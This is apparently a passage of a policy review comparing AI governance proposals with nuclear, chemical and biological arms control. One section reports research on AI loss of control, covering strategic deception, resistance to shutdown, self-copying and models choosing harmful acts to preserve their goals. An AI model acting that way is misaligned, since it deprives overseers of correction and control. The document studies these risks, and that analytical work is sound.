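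Markets supply much less safety when a harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on people other than the buyer and seller, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many harms from superintelligence to have these features. A company that sells an AI model for drug design will take credit for the drugs, but he doubts that it would accept blame if someone else used its methods in a different model to design a prion, an infectious protein.

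The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, objects that this contrast gives markets too much credit. Much of the safety that markets seem to supply exists because laws and institutions assign the cost of a harm to whoever could have prevented it. In aviation, for example, safety comes from aircraft certification and crash investigations as well as from passengers' fear of crashes. The objection seems right. If investigators can trace a harm to a company that can afford to pay for it, a liability law can give the company a financial reason to prevent it. Liability works badly when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or when civilisation ends and nobody can collect compensation.

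Nielsen also worries that a laboratory can discover a threat much faster than a society can build institutions to deal with it. In a passage that nescio13 quotes, he imagines that all the technological problems of the twentieth century, including hydrogen bombs and the ozone hole, had arrived in 1901, followed by an equally hard set in 1902 and another in 1903. He thinks the world would eventually have become liable to collapse. The blogger replies that societies handled several of these problems at the same time, across ideological divides, though it helped that a few superpowers could tell everyone else what to do.

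The thought experiment assumes that superintelligence would speed up invention a hundredfold without speeding up defence. *Which Future?* gives no argument that this would happen, though the case for acting now depends heavily on it. In his 2024 essay, Nielsen wrote that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the dangers of science and technology to future generations. So although his reasons for the broad view apply to every powerful technology, his sense of urgency comes mostly from AI.

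### Surveillance that protects the people it watches

Fire, aviation and nuclear safety all depend on monitoring, which gives power to whoever does it. Nielsen accepts that surveillance is often necessary, but he does not want it to depend on a trusted authority, which he calls a single point of failure and a recipe for authoritarianism. He would prefer limits enforced by cryptography or the laws of physics. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a DNA supplier could screen an order without exposing the customer's design. With a physical zero-knowledge proof, an inspector could confirm that a nuclear warhead is real without learning how it works.

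Bostrom's structured transparency has the same aim, but it works by requiring several parties to agree before anyone looks. Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to build the kind of surveillance he wants. His examples also cover only the easier part of the problem, since each involves one narrow question about a known object. A system meant to detect dangers nobody has listed would have to examine much more, and it is not obvious that cryptography can keep that private.

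Nielsen's programme shares the central feature of stewardship, continuing responsibility, though he does not call it that. He writes that a civilisation has to solve the problem of supplying safety over and over.

### Aguirre's case that AGI differs in kind

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that every company and country racing to build AGI believes it would be the best steward of the resulting power. He thinks they are all mistaken, because AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to them.

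Aguirre's argument depends on a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many subjects) and intelligence (being good at mental tasks). An AI system with one or two of these is a tool. A chess program is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that needs constant direction is general but not autonomous. People have all three, which is why they run companies and software does not. A system that matched or exceeded the best people on all three could replace them entirely, and Aguirre calls it a second species of intelligence. Other dangerous technologies, such as plutonium, can't make plans and need someone to use them.

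Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Governments would require developers to measure and report their compute, the amount of calculation that they use to train and run AI models.
- They would set hard caps on compute for both purposes, with security features in the chips to help enforce them. The cap on running a model is meant to limit how fast it operates.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of weaker or narrower systems would be exempt.
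- The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone built them, and others would face lighter rules.

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which avoids the combination and could still speed up medicine and science. He writes that societies can govern the risks of such tools "like those of other powerful technologies". So he does not oppose governing the rest of the class, and he thinks people broadly know how to do it. He cites existing limits on nuclear technology and on the bioengineering of humans as evidence that people can also refuse to build AGI.

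Evo 2 is an awkward case for this proposal. It is not general or autonomous, so it would face lighter rules than AGI, yet a model of that kind might one day help someone design a virus. Aguirre counts the spread of destructive capabilities among the dangers of AGI, but someone with a good enough narrow tool could gain such capabilities without AGI.

Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of a broader problem, too much destructive power in one place. An obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage for a dictator or a cult, so he thinks it matters less whether a person or the machine is in charge. His argument is partly persuasive, and Aguirre agrees that many of the risks would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted.

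But Nielsen also calls superintelligence a kind of "recipe for ruin", though he elsewhere defines these recipes as simple, cheap and easy to follow, and superintelligence would be none of these, at least at first. A system that already ran power stations and factories could also cause a disaster without inventing a new weapon, and protecting the world against weapons would not help much. The remedies for loss of control therefore need separate attention, even if loss of control belongs to the same broad class.

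### A halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a more detailed version of the AGI-first case. The institute has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. They write that humanity could probably survive war, unemployment or misuse caused by AI, but might never recover if a superintelligence took control.

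The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would lead an executive council and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

Limits on training are the core of the proposal. They are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

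| Total computation in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

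Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the prohibited scale. But they would pass the lower limit in about a week, so inspectors could easily miss small violations.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes AI more capable or that would undermine verification. They regret this but consider it necessary, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills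 for the banned research. Governments would scrutinise these people heavily, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, to detect an offence that would consist of writing down an idea.

The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus among researchers about which methods work. The proposal has major drawbacks, including lost benefits, damage to industry and powers that a government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate far more power, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. The 10% figure comes from surveys and expert opinion because nobody can measure the risk.

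Scher and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that people should build defences and adapt. They argue that defence may be infeasible against some technologies, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defence is possible, attackers may strike before it is ready. Superintelligence could also invent new kinds of weapon. Nielsen's diagnosis is similar, but Scher and colleagues conclude that superintelligence should be stopped, while he argues for protecting people from what it might invent. If such weapons are possible, though, human scientists could also discover them, only more slowly. A halt would then give people more time, but they would still have to use it to build defences.

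### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

The AGI-first case is stronger if AI systems can escape control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deceiving people strategically and resisting shutdown. Three of the researchers rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They then combined these ratings into a verdict on each property.

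They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support. They called AI systems' ability to copy themselves to other computers and keep running speculative, because the evidence was mixed. They rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", although more generous scoring would reverse that rating.

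The labels describe the quality of the evidence, not probability. No study received the top rating for how well its results would carry over to real use. In one set of tests, for example, researchers gave 16 major models a scenario where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. A model that chose the harmful act might have been protecting itself or solving the puzzle it had been given. The reviewed studies only cover models up to mid-2025, so the review leaves out the AI incidents of 2026.

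Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results, and three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. If anything, both facts would favour a more alarming verdict than the one they reached. They still argue that weak evidence is a reason to investigate further, because loss of control could be irreversible and may appear only in more capable systems.

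Uuk and colleagues want regulators to analyse misuse and loss of control separately because the remedies differ. This fits a broad system with a separate branch for loss of control at least as well as it fits a system for AGI alone. They point out that persuasion and self-copying also matter for misuse, so the same tests can cover both risks. They also warn regulators not to divert resources from risks that have stronger evidence.

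### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the starting point of the AGI-first case. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, so AI could still have enormous effects. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025), they complain that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species", which is how Aguirre treats it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

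Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, though, because an attacker can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their answer relies on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

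Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means preventing most people from getting dangerous AI capabilities. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and it was enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are widely known and the public can get capabilities close to the best within a few months. To enforce nonproliferation in AI, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. It would then face demands to impose similar controls on the next dual-use technology. Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of state power, and they point to past American attempts to restrict encryption software and bomb-making instructions on the internet.

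Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by improving their products and issuing fixes faster, and some paid strangers to report flaws. Governments did not restrict computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker had help from AI, so they would belong in a regime that covers the whole class of dangerous technologies.

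The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also explains why governments neglect resilience. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is not good at this. Restricting a few AI companies needs only an order from the executive branch, and people like the idea of making the companies pay. This explanation is probably right about the politics, but it also counts against the essay's own proposal, because a policy that depends on competence throughout government is risky for a country that lacks it.

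Their examples come mainly from a field where victims can recover, as when a hospital restores its files from a backup. Deaths in a pandemic cannot be reversed. Resilience also requires that people keep control of the tools. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, lists four groups of resilience measures, one of which explicitly depends on AI remaining under human control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the original essay, the first being that advanced AI will spread slowly.

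Nielsen agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that defences should be out in the world and that safeguards inside a model are fragile. But he expects superintelligence to produce dangers that no society has prepared for, while they think normal policymaking can cope if governments take it seriously.

### AI inside other dangerous technologies

Choosing between governing AGI alone and governing the whole class assumes that each technology can have its own rules. *Converging Risks*, a 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, describes AI as a general-purpose capability that is already entering biology, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and the military. The report is based on discussions with experts about these four fields. In an essay on the same project, the federation concludes that AI adds a new category of risk and also changes the speed and scale of existing risks and the way they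 interact.

Bostrom's problem of dangerous individuals illustrates why AI and biotechnology might need to be governed together. If an AI system helped a million people do biological work that only ten thousand specialists could do before, it would increase the number of potential attackers a hundredfold, even if it stayed under control and invented nothing. Regulators could respond by limiting the model or by controlling biological equipment and DNA. Someone has to compare these options, which will be hard for a regulator responsible for only one of the two fields.

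The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) recommends studying AI models together with the people and organisations that use them. It borrows a national security method that divides a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. A faulty warning from an AI system, for instance, is much more dangerous in a nuclear command centre whose officers have four minutes to decide than in an office where someone can check it the next day. The 18-month project relied heavily on expert judgement, so it is better evidence of where specialists see connections than of how large the added risk is.

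### Facts that would decide the disputes

Two hard cases show how the proposals differ. In one, a customer misuses a narrow biology model. In the other, a general AI system escapes control. Some entries extend a proposal's reasoning to a case it does not discuss in detail.

| Proposal | Misused biology model | General AI system that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Defences around the technology (Nielsen) | Expects safeguards to fail and protects potential victims | Includes technical alignment, but as a secondary goal |
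| Gates on AGI (Aguirre) | Allows the model under lighter rules | Tries to stop anyone from building the system |
| Halt to superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Makes exceptions for safe, narrow AI | Stops training and research before the system exists |
| Resilience (Knight First Amendment Institute) | Screens DNA orders and tracks materials | Expects people to stay in control |

Rules for AGI alone are not enough if a narrow tool lets people with modest training cause a catastrophe. Researchers could measure this fairly directly by giving volunteers a biology model, asking them to carry out laboratory tasks with harmless organisms that resemble the dangerous ones, and comparing their results with those of volunteers who had only the internet. A large difference would support broad governance. If volunteers with the model kept failing at the practical work, it would be reasonable to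 focus more on AGI.

It is harder to find out whether loss of control needs its own regime. The answer depends on whether a capable AI system would resist correction in ordinary use and succeed against people trying to stop it. Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because a fully realistic test could cause the disaster. Governments will probably have to decide on partial evidence, such as small failures in systems that people can still switch off.

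The dispute between restriction and resilience depends on how long a restriction keeps a capability out of general use and how long defenders need to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction delays general use by a few months at most. That may be enough time to repair important software, and they accept that giving defenders early access can help, but it is nowhere near enough to refit the world's buildings against airborne disease. A short delay followed by wide access therefore looks sensible if most of the danger is in software, but if it is in biology, governments would need controls that last for years or physical defences that they begin building well before the danger arrives.

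Whether such lasting controls are possible for AI depends on how much computation the second and third developers to reach a capability need. Scher and colleagues are right that training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated industry, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right that imitators have followed within months. Both claims would remain true if reaching a capability first took huge amounts of computation and copying it took much less. Inspectors can count chips as long as copying still takes a lot of computation. If the hardware needed could fit in an office, enforcing a halt would require searching offices, and many of its supporters would presumably become less enthusiastic about it.

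## Nuclear technology: control through a scarce material

Every country that has built an atomic bomb has had to make or obtain the same rare material, however much it learned from the countries before it. The basic physics has been public for about eighty years, but making the material still requires large, expensive plants. Nuclear technology is therefore the most favourable case for control by restriction.

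### Why fissile material is the chokepoint

In arms control, fissile material means plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. Neither exists in nature in useful amounts. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

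Such plants take years to build and need specialised parts that few companies sell. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they move across a border. They also see a sharp line between peaceful and military use, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor reprocessing.

The line between civil and military nuclear technology is blurred. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it to bomb grade, and Japan has built a civil reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to turn spent fuel into new fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought it highly unlikely that Japan would want nuclear weapons, but warned that its plants would make them far easier to acquire if it changed its mind. Carnegie also expected Rokkasho to make it harder to persuade Iran not to build similar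 plants.

### Two plans for international ownership

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, American officials proposed taking the dangerous part of the nuclear industry away from national governments. The first version of the proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March. It is named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, though the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the thinking. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko responded with a counterproposal a few days later.

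| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and dangerous plants | An international authority controls the mines and runs the plants | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| Violations | No fixed penalties, but early warning for everyone else | Fixed penalties that no veto could block | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
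| American bombs | The United States gives up its monopoly in stages | Disposal once the controls work | Destruction within three months |

Lilienthal's advisers wanted the international authority to own all enrichment plants because they did not trust inspection. If countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the product. Under the authority's monopoly, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The advisers would also have spread the authority's plants around the world, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

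Baruch thought this was too weak without punishment. He wanted penalties agreed in advance for possessing a bomb, separating the material for one, or seizing the authority's property. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Without a veto, it could also have faced punishment by a United Nations in which most members sided with Washington. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites one study that concludes Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and another that also attributes the plan's failure to secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Baruch's veto clause made agreement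 less likely, but dropping the clause would not have changed the order in which the two sides had to make concessions. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in 1945, so he might have refused a fairer plan too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### The bargain that governments accepted

International ownership was never again a serious negotiating position. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful uses and check that they stayed peaceful. Vermeer accepts that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons, though many parts of today's control system also grew out of it.

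The centre of that system is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, a three-part bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get one and to negotiate towards disarmament. All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

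The treaty has 191 members, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Governments had settled for an arrangement Lilienthal's advisers distrusted, in which countries own the plants and inspectors visit them. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that even this arrangement became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

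IAEA checks are called safeguards. Under the original agreements, a government declared its nuclear material and inspectors mostly verified what it had declared. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997 and countries may choose to join, was designed to find what a government leaves out. Countries that join must report work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs to detect the traces that enrichment leaves in dust. Britain is allowed to have nuclear weapons, so its protocol, published by the UK government (2018), has a narrower purpose. Britain must describe nuclear fuel cycle research that it conducts with countries that aren't allowed to have these weapons, or that is relevant to those countries.

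Exporting countries added their own controls after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and on what conditions. The United States also has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which get fuel, according to Klyman and Piliero. Only a few of these agreements contain a flat promise not to enrich, though Klyman and Piliero describe it as a general condition. Most require American consent for work on American-supplied material. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around supplier controls by building a network that bought parts from companies in several countries and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

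### How inspectors count plutonium

Material accountancy works like stocktaking in a shop. Inspectors take the amount of plutonium a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". CNIC's *Data*, a page by a Japanese campaign group, explains that the two figures never match exactly in a plant that handles large amounts. Some plutonium sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every instrument is slightly inaccurate.

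Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, or 80 kg. That uncertainty is ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" for plutonium, 8 kg, which is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb.

The 1% is realistic, since it is the agency's own planning figure for plutonium in reprocessing plants. It is a standard deviation, so even with no theft, the plant's books would be wrong by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three. To keep false alarms down to 5% of theft-free years, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. Stealing 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing from the books alone.

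The tonnage is also realistic. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) projected that Rokkasho would produce up to 8 tonnes a year. *Japan Moves to Reduce Plutonium Reserves Amid International Concern* puts full output at 7 tonnes, which would lower the uncertainty to 70 kg.

More frequent stocktaking makes a sudden theft easier to detect. In one month the example plant handles about 667 kg, with an uncertainty of just under 7 kg, and the chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing rises to about one in three. It helps less against someone who takes a little every month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel and leave about 23 kg of uncertainty over the year. If they share a cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument, they add up to the full 80 kg.

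Inspectors therefore rely on much more than accounting records. They put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, check that the pipes match the drawings, and monitor the liquid in the tanks. The IAEA's definition of containment, which the reactor manufacturer GE Vernova quotes, includes the walls of a storage room or pool, because material cannot leave without passing through them.

Greenpeace claimed that tens of kilograms a year could disappear from Rokkasho without detection. The arithmetic supports this if accountancy is the only safeguard, but a thief would also have to get the plutonium past the seals and cameras. A government that diverts material from its own plant is harder to guard against, since it controls the building and employs the engineers. The Carnegie Endowment reports that many specialists would prefer to keep weapon-usable material out of civilian industry altogether.

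### Ten nuclear states

President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could have. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, which leaves nine. (He does not count Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory.)

The treaty only partly explains why more countries didn't build a bomb. Many that could have were allies of the United States and relied on its protection, and others saw little use for an expensive weapon that would alarm their neighbours. Kennedy also meant his forecast as a warning, to win support for controls. But the scarcity of fissile material probably helped in all these cases, because it slowed bomb programmes enough to give allies time to object and governments time to change their minds.

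Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a government declares. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre during the 1980s while it ran a secret enrichment programme, partly on the same site. They learned the full extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider powers. The Additional Protocol was the main response. Inspectors did better in early 2003, when they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme, and nobody found any after the American-led invasion.

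Inspectors caught North Korea's violation early, but detection made little difference. In 1992 they analysed samples and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A deal froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA cannot force a country to comply. It reports to the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty each have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The Council has repeatedly sanctioned North Korea without reversing the programme.

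Iran's case is unresolved. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67%, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran and the agency agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over in November.

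When the bombing started, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the estimate is old and that nobody can verify how much of the uranium remains or where it is. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, but the attacks began on the day inspectors were due to see it, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

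The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. They also ended the measurements that would show whether Iran had kept enough material for a bomb. Without inspectors, outsiders cannot tell whether the damage to the plants matters more than the loss of those measurements. The inability to rule out diversion is not evidence that it happened, and Iran denies wanting a weapon.

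### The position in late 2026

A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, further damaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors got into the Bushehr power station in September but nowhere else. That month the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in November the agency suggested a gradual return to inspections, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling".

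The same dispute dominated the NPT Review Conference in April and May 2026. Members hold these meetings about every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that negotiators had dropped a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the draft to a decision.

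The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail to agree on a final document; the last agreement was in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that the conferences should not focus on regional quarrels. That diagnosis may be too narrow, since Viet said that delegates disagreed about more than one section. Negotiators had already tried to save the text by removing any expression of concern about North Korea and a direct call for new talks between Washington and Moscow, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty remains in force without a final document, but countries without the bomb have less reason to think that the nuclear powers are keeping their side of the bargain.

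The last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, also expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) adds that each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 the two countries had to rely largely on their own intelligence.

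The end of New START left the United States and Russia without a bilateral nuclear limit for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow says Washington never answered its offer to keep the warhead limits for another year, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. President Trump wants China included, but China declines because its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November, the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, declared that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

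### Which features carry over to AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this history, including calls for an "IAEA for AI". Hatz finds that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require the technologies to be alike. They draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary to describe rivalry between states, warnings about failed plans, and precedents for ambitious ideas such as international ownership. She argues that it is useful even to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. These are good reasons to study the history, but they don't support any particular policy. Her review covers only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and the people who wrote them presumably expected it to help.

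The nuclear approach of controlling a physical input partly carries over to AGI. Several works in the review propose treating advanced chips somewhat like fissile material. Inspectors could count chips exactly, without the measurement error that affects plutonium accounting. But chips aren't radioactive, which makes a hidden stock harder to detect, and counting them does not reveal what they are computing. Open-weight models also have no nuclear equivalent, because people can copy them without the chips that trained them.

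The division between civilian and military use is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear technology. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% or 90%. Klyman and Piliero point out that an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and no measurement separates the two uses. A study in Hatz's review suggests designing military and civilian systems so that inspectors can tell them apart, as negotiators learned to do with missiles. This might work for a weapon's guidance system, but it is hard to see how it would work for a general model that both an army and a hospital use.

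The number of developers matters as well. Governments ran the early bomb programmes, but Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. There is also less agreement on the danger, since nothing in AI has had the effect of Hiroshima. Vermeer sensibly suggests that a nuclear-style regime might suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored.

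The safety rules for nuclear power stations may transfer better to AI, because they don't depend on a scarce material. Operators must show in advance that the risk is below a set level, report near misses, and carry insurance for accidents. Hatz finds the researchers who study these rules fairly optimistic, though they admit that regulators understand how reactors work much better than how AI models work. Such rules reduce accidents but do little to stop a government that wants a weapon.

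The bargain behind the NPT may be the hardest part to copy. A country that gives up the bomb can still have nuclear electricity, because reactor fuel can't be used in a weapon without further enrichment. Under some proposals in Hatz's review, countries would similarly accept limits on advanced AI in exchange for a share of its benefits. But with a general-purpose technology, the capability those countries want for their economies is often the same one that others are trying to withhold.

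## Chemical and biological weapons: banning a purpose instead of a substance

Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium, a material that few peaceful users need. Plastics factories handle gases that armies used as weapons in the First World War, and vaccine makers grow the germs their vaccines protect against. Banning the substances would have shut down much of the chemical industry and part of medicine. Governments banned a purpose instead, first in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, and then in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993.

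### The general purpose criterion

Lawyers call this device the general purpose criterion. Article II of the CWC counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the "types and quantities" must fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals for reasons unrelated to their toxicity, for example as rocket fuel. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

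Article I of the BWC, also in NTI's collection, applies the same test to germs and toxins. Members may not make or keep them in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The Red Cross (ICRC) overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, points out that the prohibition is therefore not absolute.

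Nobody can directly observe what a substance is intended for, so its type and quantity serve as evidence. A clinic may keep botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, because doctors use minute doses to treat muscle spasms. Medical use would not explain kilograms of it in a warehouse.

The criterion's main strength is that it covers weapons nobody has invented yet. In 2018, attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The agent was on none of the CWC's lists, but it was still illegal because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. Members added the Novichok family to the lists the following year.

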